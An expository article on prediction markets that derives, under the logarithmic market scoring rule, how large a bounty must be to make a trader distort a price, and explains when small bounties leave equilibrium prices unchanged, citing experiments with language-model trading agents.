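# Paying a trader to distort a price: when small bounties should fail, and how language-model agents respond to them

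## Prediction markets, private signals and bounties

In a prediction market, people trade contracts on whether a future event will happen, and the price serves as a forecast. *Gaming Prediction Markets* (Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2009) gives the example of a company that wants to know whether a product will launch on time. The company lets its staff trade a contract that pays $1 if the launch is on time and nothing otherwise. Managers, developers and administrative assistants each know something different about the project and can make money by trading on it, so the price pools what they know.

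The accuracy of such a forecast depends on traders having reasons to trade honestly. Someone who wants the launch to look late can offer a developer money to sell contracts that the developer would otherwise buy. A bounty is a payment like this, made from outside the market for trading the way the payer wants. It is also a bribe if trading that way would mislead others or betray a client. A developer who cares only about money will turn down the offer if it is smaller than the profit from honest trading. How large must a bounty be to change what a trader does?

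### Contracts, prices and private signals

Contracts on Polymarket, a large online prediction market, have the same $1-or-nothing form. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026), in *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, describe a buyer who paid 8 cents for a contract on Donald Trump winning the 2024 US presidential election. The buyer made 92 cents when Trump won, and would have lost the 8 cents otherwise. If the event has probability q, the contract is worth q dollars on average. A risk-neutral trader, meaning one who cares only about average profit, will therefore buy at any price below their own estimate of q and sell at any price above it. Chen and Vaughan (2010), in *A New Understanding of Prediction Markets Via No-Regret Learning*, explain that this is why people read the current price as the traders' collective estimate of the probability.

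A prediction market's price only approximates traders' mean belief. Manski (2004), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, questioned whether the price can be read this way when risk-neutral traders disagree with one another and stake everything they own whenever the price differs from their belief. At a price of $0.33, a buyer's money covers twice as many contracts as a seller's, so supply meets demand only if there are twice as many sellers as buyers. The price is then the 67th percentile of beliefs, not the mean. Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, replied that this is an extreme case. Under one common model of risk aversion, the price equals the mean belief. Under others, it is usually within about a percentage point of the mean, provided beliefs are not too widely spread.

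The gaps are widest near 0 and 1, and some field evidence suggests that very low prices overstate the chance of an event. In Polymarket records covering 588 million trades, Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe found that purchases below 10 cents lost about 19 cents per dollar spent. The estimate is imprecise, however, and the loss becomes a gain of about 4 cents when they group related contracts by event and weight each event equally. Any such mispricing matters less for bounties than it might seem, because what a trader gives up by accepting one depends on the trader's own belief, whether or not the price matches the crowd's average.

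That belief often rests on a private signal, which is information about the outcome that one trader has and the others lack. In another example from Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues, a market forecasts whether a manufacturer made a batch of goods from good or poor materials. A unit has a 10% chance of breaking in its first month if the materials were poor and a 1% chance if they were good, and each customer sees only their own unit. If everyone starts out thinking good and poor equally likely, a customer whose unit broke should now put the chance of poor materials at 0.10/(0.10 + 0.01), or about 0.91. A customer whose unit survived should lower their estimate only to about 0.48. If the market price still puts the chance of poor materials at 0.50, the customer with the broken unit can expect a substantial profit from trading, while the other can expect almost none.

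### The logarithmic market scoring rule

To profit from a broken unit in an ordinary market, the customer needs somebody to trade with. The economist Robin Hanson saw that when one person has information and everyone else knows they have none, no sensible person takes the other side. Scoring rules were already used to get an honest estimate from one person, by paying according to the probability the person gave to what then happened, but they offered no good way to merge several people's estimates. *Combinatorial Information Market Design* (Hanson, 2003) combined scoring rules with markets. Anyone may replace the current forecast at any time and collect the scoring-rule payment for the new one, provided they pay the previous forecaster's scoring-rule payment. A patron who wants the forecast starts the chain and pays the last forecaster.

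The most widely studied version uses logarithms, and Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, set out its properties. In practice the logarithmic market scoring rule, or LMSR, is an automated market maker: a program that always stands ready to buy or sell and adjusts the price after each trade. A trader who moves the price from p to r receives

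- b·ln(r/p) if the event happens, and
- b·ln((1−r)/(1−p)) if it does not,

where ln is the natural logarithm and b, the liquidity parameter, is a sum of money that the patron chooses in advance. A negative amount is a loss.

Suppose b = $100 and a trader moves the price from 0.50 to 0.90. The trader makes 100·ln(1.8) = $58.78 if the event happens and loses $160.94 if it does not, since 100·ln(0.2) = −160.94. In terms of contracts, the trader buys about 220 as the price climbs from 50 to 90 cents, at a total cost of $160.94, or roughly 73 cents each. The contracts pay $219.72 if the event happens, for a profit of $58.78, and nothing otherwise.

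That is a lot to risk for $58.78, and the trade makes sense only for someone who thinks the chance is above 73%. For a trader who believes the chance is 90%, the average profit from stopping at different prices is as follows.

| Price the trader moves to | Result if the event happens | Result if it does not | Average result at a belief of 0.90 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.70 | +$33.65 | −$51.08 | +$25.17 |
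| 0.80 | +$47.00 | −$91.63 | +$33.14 |
| 0.90 | +$58.78 | −$160.94 | +$36.81 |
| 0.95 | +$64.19 | −$230.26 | +$34.74 |
| 0.99 | +$68.31 | −$391.20 | +$22.36 |

A trader does best by moving the price to their own belief. Stopping short forgoes expected profit, and going further means buying contracts for more than the trader thinks they are worth. This holds for any belief and any starting price, as long as the trader is risk-neutral, has enough cash and does not plan to trade again.

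For a given price move, a trader's possible gain and loss are proportional to b. With b = $10, a trade that moves the price from 0.50 to 0.90 gains $5.88 if the event happens and loses $16.09 if it does not, so moving the price is cheap, but honest trading also earns little. The patron pays for liquidity, and in a two-outcome market that opens at 0.50 can lose at most b·ln 2, or $69.31 when b is $100. This limit holds however many people trade, because each trader pays off the previous one and the patron's loss depends only on the first and last forecasts.

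### Two traders in equilibrium

An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each trader, in which no trader can gain by changing only their own. In the batch-of-goods example, two customers, Alice and Bob, trade once each, with Alice first. The price opens at 0.50. Alice's strategy is to move it to 0.91 if her unit broke and to 0.48 if it did not. Bob's strategy is to infer from Alice's price whether her unit broke, combine that with whether his own did, and move the price to the resulting probability. If both units broke, he moves it to 0.99. If only hers did, he moves it to 0.90.

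These two strategies are an equilibrium because neither trader can do better by changing theirs. Bob trades last, so the LMSR pays him most, on average, for moving the price to what he believes. Alice's payment depends only on the price she found and the price she left, and Bob's later trade cannot change it, so she too does best by being honest. The equilibrium is separating because Alice trades differently on different signals, which lets Bob infer her signal from her trade. The final price is the one the market would have reached if both signals had been public, which economists call information aggregation.

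If Alice can trade again after Bob, she might be tempted to mislead him first and profit from his mistake. Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues showed that honest trading remains the only equilibrium when the signals, like the broken units, are independent of each other once the quality of the materials is fixed. This result can fail with other kinds of signal, or if Alice has a financial stake in the final price. With such a stake, she might move the price to 0.91 even if her unit is intact, and if Bob knew about the stake, he would have reason to doubt the price.

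All of this assumes that traders can infer a signal from a price, which language-model agents can do up to a point. In *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, Galanis (2026) ran 1,772 LMSR markets with teams of three such agents, at a liquidity setting equivalent to b = 100 and with no payment beyond trading profit. In the easiest design, each agent saw one of three yes-or-no signals, and the contract paid out if at least two were "yes". A first trader who sees "yes" should move the price to 0.75. A second trader who also sees "yes" can infer the first one's signal and move the price to 1. The agents did this well, and the median market finished with the winning contract priced at almost $1. In the hardest design, each agent saw the other two agents' signals but not its own, and the contract paid out only if exactly two were "yes". The median price there was 0.50, which is uninformative.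 More capable models, tested in April 2026, did better in the easier designs but not in the hardest one.

### What a bounty pays for

People pay to move forecasts because other people act on them. *Market Manipulation with Outside Incentives* (Chen, Gao and colleagues) describes how GE Energy let employees trade securities on ideas for new technology in 2005 and 2006, then gave research funding to the ideas with the highest average price over the last five days. An employee with a favourite idea therefore had reason to want its price to rise. The paper also describes a hypothetical health agency that uses a market forecast to decide how much flu vaccine to buy, while a vaccine manufacturer trades in that market. *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (Rasooly and Rozzi, 2025) reports that politicians have bet on themselves in the hope of looking more electable.

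Someone who prefers to have another person trade for them can pay for several things. The simplest is an order, such as $20 for selling 50 contracts, whatever happens to the price afterwards. The trader gets paid even if others immediately push the price back, so the payer bears the risk of getting nothing useful.

A bounty on the price at a stated time shifts that risk to the trader. It may be fixed, such as $50 if the market closes below 0.30, or price-linked, such as $2 for every cent by which the closing price falls. The incentives differ because the fixed bounty pays nothing for a close at 0.31 and no more for a close at 0.10 than for one at 0.29, while the price-linked bounty pays more for every further cent the closing price falls.

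A payer can also buy the outcome by paying the developer to delay the launch. Chakraborty and Das (2014), in *On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly*, model traders who can influence the outcome. Two players trade one after the other in a scoring-rule market, and a later vote decides what their contracts pay. The developer would have to weigh the possible consequences of sabotage at work as well as the lost trading profit. Worse for the forecast, a developer who has agreed to delay the launch can sell contracts, correctly expecting it to be late.

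The patron's subsidy in an LMSR and a bounty are both outside money. The subsidy goes to traders who improve the forecast, whichever way they move the price, while a bounty pays for moving the price in a chosen direction, whether or not that direction is correct.

A stake that the trader already holds elsewhere is harder to separate from a bounty. The vaccine manufacturer profits from a high forecast even though nobody has offered to pay it for one. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) studies traders who hold a contract on an asset's price and then trade the asset shortly before settlement to push its price in their favor. In both cases there is no offer to refuse, but the incentive can be the same as a bounty's. Chen, Gao and colleagues model the manufacturer's outside profit as an amount that never falls as the final price rises, which also describes a price-linked bounty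 for raising the price. A stake in the event creates a different incentive. The manufacturer earns more in a bad flu season, but buying contracts does not make the season worse. If it is risk-neutral and nobody acts on the forecast, its best trade is therefore the same as that of a trader with no stake.

Given these distinctions, the opening question becomes how much the payer must offer. A trader who believes 0.90 in a market at 0.50, with b = $100, expects to make $36.81 by trading honestly. That trader should refuse $5 to push the price down to 0.30 instead, but should accept $500. The acceptance threshold lies between these amounts. It is the smallest bounty that leaves a profit-maximising trader no worse off for doing what the payer asks. The LMSR fixes every trading payment in advance, so the threshold for a given request can be calculated from the trader's belief, the current price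 and b.

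## The profit a trader gives up by accepting a bounty

A trader who accepts a bounty gives up the profit from honest trading and takes the profit or loss from the requested trade instead. The acceptance threshold is the difference between the two. In the running example, the trader's belief is 0.90, the price is 0.50 and b = $100, so the profit from honest trading is $36.81. A payer who wants the trader to stay out must offer at least that much, because staying out earns nothing. A payer who wants the price at 0.30 must offer more, because the trader would have to sell contracts for less than the trader thinks they are worth.

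### How wrong a price looks to a trader

The threshold depends on how far the final price is from the trader's belief, and the LMSR has its own measure of that distance. Suppose two people forecast an event, one at 90% and the other at 50%, and each gets a score equal to the logarithm of the probability they gave to the actual outcome. If the true chance is 90%, the first forecaster will score higher on average, and the average lead measures how poor the 50% forecast is.

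For a belief q and a price p, the average lead is

D(q‖p) = q·ln(q/p) + (1−q)·ln((1−q)/(1−p)).

The first term covers the case where the event happens, and the second covers the case where it does not. With q = 0.90 and p = 0.50, the 90% forecaster leads by ln(1.8), or 0.588, if the event happens and trails by 1.609 if it does not. The forecaster's expected lead is therefore 0.9 × 0.588 − 0.1 × 1.609 = 0.368.

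Statisticians call D the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is zero when the two probabilities are equal and positive otherwise. Unlike an ordinary distance, it depends on their order. D(0.50‖0.90) is 0.511 and D(0.90‖0.50) is 0.368, so treating a 50% chance as 90% is a worse mistake than treating a 90% chance as 50%.

### Deriving the threshold

Under the LMSR, a trader with belief q who moves the price from p to r expects to make

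b·[q·ln(r/p) + (1−q)·ln((1−r)/(1−p))].

Devanur, Dudík and colleagues (2015), in *Budget Constraints in Prediction Markets*, write this as the difference between two divergences. Since r/p equals q/p divided by q/r, ln(r/p) equals ln(q/p) − ln(q/r). The second logarithm splits in the same way, and collecting the terms gives

expected profit = b·D(q‖p) − b·D(q‖r).

The trader can't control the first term, and the second reaches its minimum of zero when r = q. Honest profit is therefore b·D(q‖p). A trader who leaves the price at r instead of q gives up b·D(q‖r), which is the threshold for accepting a bounty.

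In the running example, a trader who pushes the price from 0.50 to 0.30 makes 100·ln(1.4) = $33.65 if the event does not happen and loses $51.08 if it does. A trader who believes the event has a 0.90 probability therefore expects to lose $42.61. The trader also gives up an expected profit of $36.81 from honest trading, so the threshold is $79.42, which is 100·D(0.90‖0.30). The table gives the threshold for other requests.

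| Final price the payer wants | Average trading result, starting from 0.50 | Acceptance threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.89 | +$36.75 | $0.05 |
| 0.85 | +$35.72 | $1.09 |
| 0.80 | +$33.14 | $3.67 |
| 0.70 | +$25.17 | $11.63 |
| 0.50 (stay out) | $0 | $36.81 |
| 0.30 | −$42.61 | $79.42 |
| 0.10 | −$138.97 | $175.78 |
| 0.01 | −$345.25 | $382.06 |

A $5 bounty is far too small to keep this trader out of the market, but it is more than enough to make the trader stop at 0.80. Whether a bounty is large enough therefore depends on the distortion it is meant to buy. In their model of traders with outside incentives, Chen and colleagues prove that the profit a trader gives up rises without limit as the price moves away from the trader's belief in either direction. They use this to find the highest and lowest prices a trader would be willing to report for a given outside gain. For a gain of $5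 in the running example, those limits are about 0.97 and 0.78.

A trader gives up very little expected profit by distorting the price very slightly, because expected profit is almost flat near its maximum. Stopping one cent short of 0.90 costs about 5 cents and stopping two cents short costs about 20, so doubling a small distortion roughly quadruples its cost. A trader who would rightly refuse $50 to push the price to 0.30 should therefore accept 10 cents to stop at 0.89.

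Splitting the trade into smaller ones does not make a distortion cheaper, because the expected profits on a series of trades add up to the expected profit on one trade between the same two prices. Devanur and colleagues call this property path independence. It also means that the money the trader gives up is available to whoever trades next. If the trader leaves the price at 0.30, another trader who believes 0.90 can expect to make $79.42 by correcting it.

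The patron can profit if a bribed trader distorts the price and nobody corrects it. When the closing price is the true probability, *LOPMM* (2026), a paper on automated market makers, gives the patron's average loss as b times the divergence between the closing and opening prices. A market that correctly moves from 0.50 to 0.90 costs its patron $36.81 on average, which the honest trader earns. If the true chance is 0.90 but a bribed trader leaves the price at 0.30, the patron instead gains $42.61 on average but gets a much worse forecast.

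### Market depth, information and the current price

Every threshold in the table is proportional to b. With b = $10, it takes a bounty of $7.94 to get the trader to push the price to 0.30, and with b = $1,000 it takes $794. Chen and colleagues set b to 1 in their analysis because it doesn't affect which trade is best inside the market. But b matters once someone offers a bounty in dollars. A $50 bounty is well above the threshold for 0.30 when b = $10 and far below it when b = $1,000.

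The profit a trader gives up depends just as much on the strength of their information. In the earlier batch-of-goods example, with the price at 0.50 and b = $100, a customer whose unit broke can expect to make $38.85 from honest trading, while a customer whose unit survived can expect to make only $0.11. A $1 offer to stay out should therefore fail with the first customer and succeed with the second.

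Customers don't know which of these profits they will have until they learn whether their unit breaks. If good and poor materials are equally likely, a unit has a 5.5% chance of breaking, and the average profit is $2.24. The LessWrong essay *lmsr subsidy parameter is the price of information* shows that this average always equals b times the mutual information between the signal and the outcome, which is the average amount by which the signal reduces uncertainty about the outcome. A payer therefore needs only $2.24 to keep a customer out of the market if the customer makes a binding promise before learning anything, but needs $38.85 once the unit has broken.

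Weak signals spread over many people are also cheap to suppress. A payer could keep 100 customers with intact units out of the market for about $11 in total. Someone who had seen all 100 intact units would be almost certain the materials were good and could expect to make about $69. The $11 is enough only if the customers learn nothing from one another's decisions not to trade. If they know about the offer, they may realise that the others stayed out because their units survived, and the profit from trading then rises.

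The current price determines honest profit, and so the cost of staying out, but it does not affect the threshold for a request to leave the price at 0.30. If the price started at 0.80 instead of 0.50, the trader who believes 0.90 would give up only $3.67 of honest profit but would lose more by selling down to 0.30, so the total would still be $79.42.

The starting price matters when the payer specifies a trade instead of a final price. Suppose a trader is offered $20 to sell 50 contracts and cannot trade again afterwards. If the starting price is 0.50, the sale moves it to about 0.38 and the threshold is $59.90, so the trader should refuse. If the starting price is 0.80, the sale moves it to about 0.71 and the threshold is $10.87, so the trader should accept.

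### Trading fees

Fees can make a bounty more or less attractive, depending on whether the requested trade incurs lower or higher fees than honest trading. Under the rates in force until 20 November 2026, Polymarket charged traders who accepted an existing offer at price p a fee of the number of contracts × a rate × p × (1−p). The rate was 0.04 for politics and 0.05 for economics, while geopolitical markets had no fee. *Trading Fees*, an older schedule from the exchange Kalshi, uses the same formula with a general rate of 0.07.

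Polymarket matches traders with one another instead of using an LMSR, but its fee formula becomes simple when applied to one. The fee per contract is the rate times p(1−p), and the number of contracts needed to move an LMSR price by a small amount is b times that amount divided by p(1−p). The p(1−p) terms cancel, so the total fee is the rate times b times the distance the price moves. At a rate of 0.05 and b = $100, each cent of movement costs 5 cents in fees.

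With this fee, the trader who believes the probability is 0.90 does best to stop at a price of about 0.895, and expects to make $34.82 after a $1.98 fee. The threshold for staying out also falls by about $2. The fee for pushing the price to 0.30 is only $1.00, because the move is shorter, and the threshold for that request falls from $79.42 to $78.43.

The effect is larger for a trader who has little to gain. The same fee cuts the honest profit of the customer with the surviving unit from 11 cents to less than 3. A trader whose belief was between about 0.49 and 0.51 would not trade at a price of 0.50, and would accept any payment for staying out. *Bounded-Loss Private Prediction Markets* (2017) shows that in a market with a flat fee on each small trade, a trader can still expect a profit if their belief differs from the price by at least twice the fee.

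### Traders who can wait

So far the trader has had one chance to trade. A trader who can return later may prefer to stay quiet even without a bounty, and then b·D(q‖p) overstates the profit the trader gives up by staying quiet. Ban (2018), in *Strategy-Proof Incentives for Predictions*, describes an expert who receives one signal on Sunday and another on Tuesday, with a public signal on Monday. Each signal is equally likely to be too high or too low, always by the same amount. Anyone who has one signal of each kind can calculate the answer exactly, but a single signal is not enough.

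If the expert reveals Sunday's signal, there is a 50% chance that the public will know the answer on Monday. If the expert says nothing, there is a 75% chance that the expert can announce the answer on Tuesday and collect the large payment. The expert should therefore stay silent on Sunday, and anyone who paid for that silence would be paying for something the expert already planned to do.

How common this is depends on how the traders' signals are related. Ban finds that, for normally distributed signals in an LMSR, trading honestly right away is best when the correlation between signals is low but not when it is high. The threshold is most reliable for a trader's final trade, because the trader then has no later profit to protect. Traders who can undo a distortion after collecting the bounty are a separate problem, as are bounties linked to the price, which let the trader choose how far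 to push it.

### Risk aversion and limited cash

A risk-averse trader values an uncertain profit at less than its average, which makes honest trading less attractive. *Information Aggregation in Exponential Family Markets* (2014) finds that such a trader moves an LMSR price only part of the way to their belief. The model uses exponential utility, under which a trader's wealth does not affect their attitude to a given gamble.

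For example, a trader of this kind might be just willing to accept a coin flip that wins $100 or loses $49. With the same belief of 0.90, starting price of 0.50 and b = $100, this trader would stop at 0.75 and would value the trade as much as $22.31 for certain. The threshold for staying out therefore falls from $36.81 to $22.31, and the threshold for pushing the price to 0.30 falls from $79.42 to $67.51.

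Risk aversion can lower the smallest bounty a trader will accept, but it can also raise it, because the requested trade is risky too. When the request is to push the price to 0.01, which could lose the trader $391, risk aversion raises the minimum from $382 to $403. These figures assume the bounty is certain to be paid.

Lack of cash can have a similar effect. Moving the price from 0.50 to 0.90 puts $160.94 at risk, so a risk-neutral trader with only $60 can move it no further than 0.73. Their honest profit is then $27.51, and the threshold for pushing the price to 0.30 is $70.12. Devanur and colleagues describe limited budgets as a practical reality in almost all prediction markets, so the full b·D(q‖r) will often be higher than the threshold for a trader who is short of money. The threshold still depends on comparing the requested trade with the best honest trade that this trader could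 make.

### Penalties and payers who may not pay

Chen and colleagues' basic model has no fines, and the outside payment is certain. In practice a market operator may catch the trader, and the payer may refuse to pay. For a risk-neutral trader these possibilities are easy to add. Let d be the chance of detection, F the fine, R the money value of the damage to the trader's reputation, such as future profits lost when the operator closes the account, and s the chance that the payer pays. The smallest bounty worth accepting is then

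[b·D(q‖r) + d·(F + R)] / s.

Suppose the trader who believes 0.90 is asked to push the price to 0.30. The trader has a 10% chance of being caught, which would mean a $200 fine and $100 of lost future profit, and the payer has an 80% chance of keeping the promise. The expected penalty is $30, which brings the $79.42 trading cost to $109.42. Dividing by the 0.8 chance of payment gives a threshold of $136.77. This assumes that a trader who is caught can keep the bounty. If the operator confiscates it, the trader has only a 72% chance of receiving and keeping the bounty, and the threshold rises to about $152.

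Penalties matter most for small distortions, because these cost the trader little in lost profit. The same penalty and the same doubts about the payer raise the threshold for stopping at 0.89 from 5 cents to $37.57. This assumes the same chance of detection, but the chance is probably lower because a price of 0.89 looks much like a price of 0.90. If the chance were one in a thousand, the threshold would be only 44 cents.

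The probability s also covers any conditions attached to the bounty. For example, the payer might owe a fixed bounty only if the market closes at or below 0.30. If the trader thinks there is a one-in-five chance that the price will stay there, the threshold is $397, even if the payer is completely trustworthy and there is no penalty. The trader bears the full cost of the push even if someone else reverses it.

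Some traders may also dislike misleading people and want extra money for doing so. The formula could include that amount, but it can't be calculated from the market's rules, as the trading cost can. A trader who refuses an offer below b·D(q‖r) may be maximising profit. Refusing an offer well above that amount is better evidence of some other motive, provided penalties and doubts about payment are small.

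### Whose profit counts

Everything above assumes that whoever decides on the trade also bears the loss, which is often false. A fund manager trades with clients' money, and a software agent trades with its operator's money.

Suppose an employee trades for a client, shares the client's belief of 0.90 and receives $5 privately for pushing the price from 0.50 to 0.30. The client is $79.42 worse off on average than with honest trading. What the employee gives up depends on their pay:

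- On a fixed salary, the employee loses nothing, and any bounty exceeds the trading cost.
- With a 10% share of both gains and losses, the employee loses $7.94 and should refuse the $5.
- With a bonus of 10% of any gain and no share of losses, the employee loses $4.95 in expected bonuses and should narrowly accept.

The bonus gives less protection than the equal share because the employee does not bear the losses that the push is likely to cause. With a fixed salary, only the risk of dismissal or a fine and the risk that the payer will not pay could deter a purely self-interested employee.

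It also matters who receives the bounty. If the payer puts the money into the client's account, the client comes out ahead when the bounty exceeds $79.42, and an employee who cares only about the client's wealth should then accept it. If the employee keeps the money, it doesn't compensate the client for the forgone profit, so the same employee should refuse any bounty, whether $5 or $500.

The answer is even less clear for a language-model agent. Galanis gave each agent in the LMSR experiment a starting balance of £1,000, which an agent might treat as its own money, someone else's money that it manages, or a score in a game. Suppose such an agent accepts $5 to push the price to 0.30. This is a mistake that costs $74.42 on average if the agent is trying to maximise one account that receives both the bounty and the trading profit, but it isn't a mistake if the agent's instructions tell it to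 maximise only the bounties it collects. To test the threshold, an experimenter therefore has to specify who receives the bounty, who bears the trading loss and whose total the agent should maximise.

The threshold also leaves out losses to people who rely on the forecast. If a trader accepts $80 to push a company's market to a 0.30 chance of an on-time launch, the trader comes out 58 cents ahead on average, but the company could lose thousands of dollars by canceling an advertising campaign in response.

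## Why a small bounty should leave equilibrium prices unchanged

The acceptance threshold determines whether one trader should take an offer, given what everyone else does. But other traders watch the price and may trade differently if they suspect that someone has taken a bounty. Whether a small bounty changes market prices therefore depends on all the traders' strategies together.

### The argument and its premises

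Suppose a market is in equilibrium and a payer offers one trader a bounty of B. The equilibrium survives the offer if three premises hold:

1. Without the bounty, any change of strategy would cost the trader something. If this is true of every trader, the equilibrium is strict.
2. Any change of strategy that could earn the bounty would cost the trader at least Δ in expected trading profit.
3. B is less than Δ.

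Let u be the trader's expected trading profit in equilibrium. Switching to a strategy that doesn't earn the bounty gives the trader less than u, by the first premise. Switching to one that does earn it gives at most u − Δ + B, which is also less than u since B < Δ. The trader therefore keeps the same strategy. The bounty doesn't affect anyone else's payments, so the other traders keep their strategies too, and prices don't change.

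The first premise holds in an LMSR market where each trader is risk-neutral and trades once, because the honest trade then has a higher expected profit than any other. For the second premise, Δ is the bounty threshold for accepting the qualifying trade that costs the trader least.

In the batch-of-goods market, Alice trades first, Bob trades second, the price opens at 0.50 and b = $100. A payer offers Alice money to leave the price at 0.30 or lower. Doing so would cost her $82.23 if her unit broke but only $6.81 if it survived. The equilibrium has to hold in both cases, so Δ is the smaller cost, $6.81, and a $5 offer does not change the equilibrium price.

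An Alice whose unit survived would accept a $20 offer, but the offer might not help the payer much. If Bob knows about it, he can infer that only an Alice with an intact unit would accept. He then learns as much from a price of 0.30 as he would have from 0.48, and he sets the same closing price as he would have without the offer.

### Bounties on the closing price

A payer who wants to influence a decision usually cares about the closing price, which Bob sets. Bob closes at 0.45 if he is sure both units survived, at 0.99 if he is sure both broke, and somewhere in between otherwise. So no bounty to Alice, however large, can make the market close at 0.30.

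The price can close at or below 0.50. Suppose Bob takes any price up to 0.48 as a sign that Alice's unit survived and any higher price as a sign that it broke. If Alice's unit broke, she could fool him by moving the price to 0.48, which would cost her $42.86. Bob would then close below 0.50 only if his own unit survived, which has a 91% chance, so she would need a bounty of at least $47.20. If Alice's unit survived, she has a good chance of collecting the bounty by trading honestly. A $5 bounty therefore doesn't change what Alice does in either case.

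The $47.20 depends on how Bob would interpret prices that he never sees in equilibrium. If he took any price up to 0.90 as a sign that Alice's unit survived, she could fool him by moving the price to 0.90 instead of 0.91. This would cost her about 5 cents, so a $5 bounty would more than cover it. Without a bounty, how Bob interprets such prices wouldn't matter to Alice.

### Survival is not uniqueness

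By this argument, the old equilibrium survives, but the bounty may also create new ones. Suppose the payer offers Alice $5 if the market closes at or below 0.50, and Bob takes only prices of 0.33 or lower as a sign that her unit survived. If her unit is intact, Alice must now push the price to 0.33 to have any chance of the bounty. She does so because the push costs her $4.57 and the bounty is worth $4.74 to her on average. If her unit is broken, she would have to give up about $74 to do the same, so she trades honestly. Bob's interpretation is therefore correct, and neither trader has a reason to change. The $5 bounty has moved Alice's price from 0.48 to 0.33, although Bob still closes where he would have without it.

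This equilibrium relies on an odd belief. If Alice left the price at 0.48, Bob would conclude that her unit had broken and that she had given up $42.86 for a chance at $5. Chen and colleagues exclude such beliefs in their model of outside incentives. Under their restriction, Bob can't attribute a price to an Alice who would lose by choosing it however he responded, provided an Alice with the other signal might have chosen it. They prove that honest trading is then the only equilibrium if the outside payment is too small to make imitation worthwhile. In this example, an Alice with a broken unit wouldn't leave the price below about 0.80 for $5, so Bob should conclude from a price of 0.48 that her unit hadn't broken.

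The second premise also requires a definite target. Suppose the payer instead gives Alice 10 cents for every cent by which she lowers the price she leaves. The first cent below her honest price costs her no more than about 6 cents in expected profit, so she accepts. Still smaller distortions cost her almost nothing, so there is no positive Δ that the bounty could be less than.

### Traders with several turns

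When people can trade more than once, honest trading may not be an equilibrium even without a bounty. Gao, Zhang and Chen study traders with independent signals in *What You Jointly Know Determines How You Act*. For example, each trader might see one coin flip, and the contract might pay out if more than a third of the coins land heads. In every equilibrium of the finite markets they study, a trader whose last turn comes after another's reveals nothing until the other has finished trading.

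The survival argument can still apply to such a market, but the equilibrium that survives is one in which traders withhold their information at first. This equilibrium may not be strict. A trader with two turns left after everyone else has finished earns the same by trading on either turn, so a one-cent bounty could determine which turn the trader uses.

In *Information Aggregation in Dynamic Markets with Strategic Traders*, Ostrovsky (2012) studies a scoring-rule market where traders take turns, with infinitely many turns before a deadline. Ostrovsky proves, without having to work out who trades when, that if the contract is what the paper calls separable, then in every equilibrium the price approaches the value implied by everyone's pooled information. If the contract is not separable, this fails for some starting beliefs in some equilibrium.

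To see what can go wrong, suppose Alice and Bob each flip a fair coin and see only their own result, and a contract pays $1 if the coins match. Whatever their own coin shows, each puts the chance of a match at 0.50. Their two results together determine whether the coins match, but if the price is 0.50, neither has a reason to trade.

In this kind of deadlock, every trader's estimate equals the price whatever they have seen, yet the contract's value is still in doubt. A contract is separable if no starting beliefs can produce a deadlock. For example, a contract that pays $1 only if both coins show heads is separable. Anyone who sees tails knows that the contract is worthless, so the traders' estimates can all equal a positive price whatever they see only if everyone is certain in advance that neither coin will show tails. The contract is then sure to pay $1. The estimates can all equal a price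 of zero only if the contract is worthless in every case the traders think possible. The contract's value is not in doubt in either case, so there is no deadlock.

The proof uses a hypothetical outsider who knows the traders' strategies and watches every price. The outsider's beliefs must eventually settle. If they settle while the contract's value is still in doubt, separability means that some trader can expect to profit from changing the price, and that this profit does not shrink towards zero as the deadline approaches. A profit-maximising trader would take it, so the market was not in equilibrium.

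However, Galanis and Mikhalishchev (2024) point out that small changes in traders' private information can destroy separability. It also doesn't guarantee success when traders reason less well than the theorem assumes. In Galanis's experiment with language-model agents, the contracts were separable in all four designs, but the agents still failed in the hardest one.

### A bounty in Ostrovsky's market

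An outside payment undermines the last step of the proof, because a trader may forgo a profit if someone pays them enough. Suppose the contract pays $1 if both coins show heads, Bob has seen heads, the price is 0.50 and b = $100. Alice has seen her own coin, so she knows whether the contract will pay and can make $69.31 by moving the price to 0 or 1. If a payer gives her $80 not to trade before the deadline, the price stays at 0.50, even though the contract is separable.

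A $5 payment would not keep her silent. Ostrovsky doesn't consider bounties, but the same reasoning leads to a weaker result. Near the deadline, the profit a trader leaves untouched can't exceed the bounty, or the trader would take the profit and forgo the bounty. For a $5 bounty and a belief of 0.90, the price must again lie between about 0.78 and 0.97, and this range narrows toward the trader's belief as the bounty shrinks. With a separable contract, a small enough fixed bounty should therefore leave only a small error in the final price.

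### When everyone knows about the payment

Chen and colleagues study what happens when an outside payment is large enough to disrupt honest trading. In their model, Alice trades once and then Bob trades once. Bob can also represent a group of people who each trade once after Alice. Alice receives a payment that rises with the closing price, and Bob knows this.

In one of their numerical examples, each trader has either a high or a low signal about an event, such as a bad flu season. The figures below scale the example up to b = $100 and a payment of $1 for each cent of the closing price. Alice puts the probability of the event at 0.64 if her signal is high and 0.54 if it is low. Bob's signal carries more information. If his is high, the true probability is 1 when Alice's is high and 0.90 when hers is low. If his is low, the probability is 0.10 when Alice's is high and 0 when hers is low.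 So whichever signal Bob has, convincing him that Alice's is high rather than low adds 10 cents to the closing price and $10 to her payment.

Honest trading is not an equilibrium here. If Bob trusted a price of 0.64, an Alice with a low signal would also move the price to 0.64, because she would give up $2.10 of trading profit to gain $10. An Alice with a high signal can prove that her signal is high only by moving the price past 0.64. The table shows what different prices would cost Alice, to the nearest 10 cents.

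| Price Alice moves to | Cost if her signal is high | Cost if her signal is low | Gain from convincing Bob |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.64 | $0 | $2.10 | $10 |
| 0.70 | $0.80 | $5.60 | $10 |
| 0.747 | $2.80 | $10.00 | $10 |
| 0.827 | $10.00 | $22.00 | $10 |

An Alice with a low signal would gain nothing by moving the price to 0.747 to pretend her signal is high. An Alice with a high signal can move the price there for $2.80, because she thinks the event is more likely and so expects to lose less on the extra contracts. Bob can therefore infer her signal from the price and close the market at the correct probability. The equilibrium is separating even though Alice no longer sets the price at her true estimate. The economist Michael Spence used the same logic to explain why able workers might get more education than their jobs require, because education is easier for them than for others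 who might imitate them.

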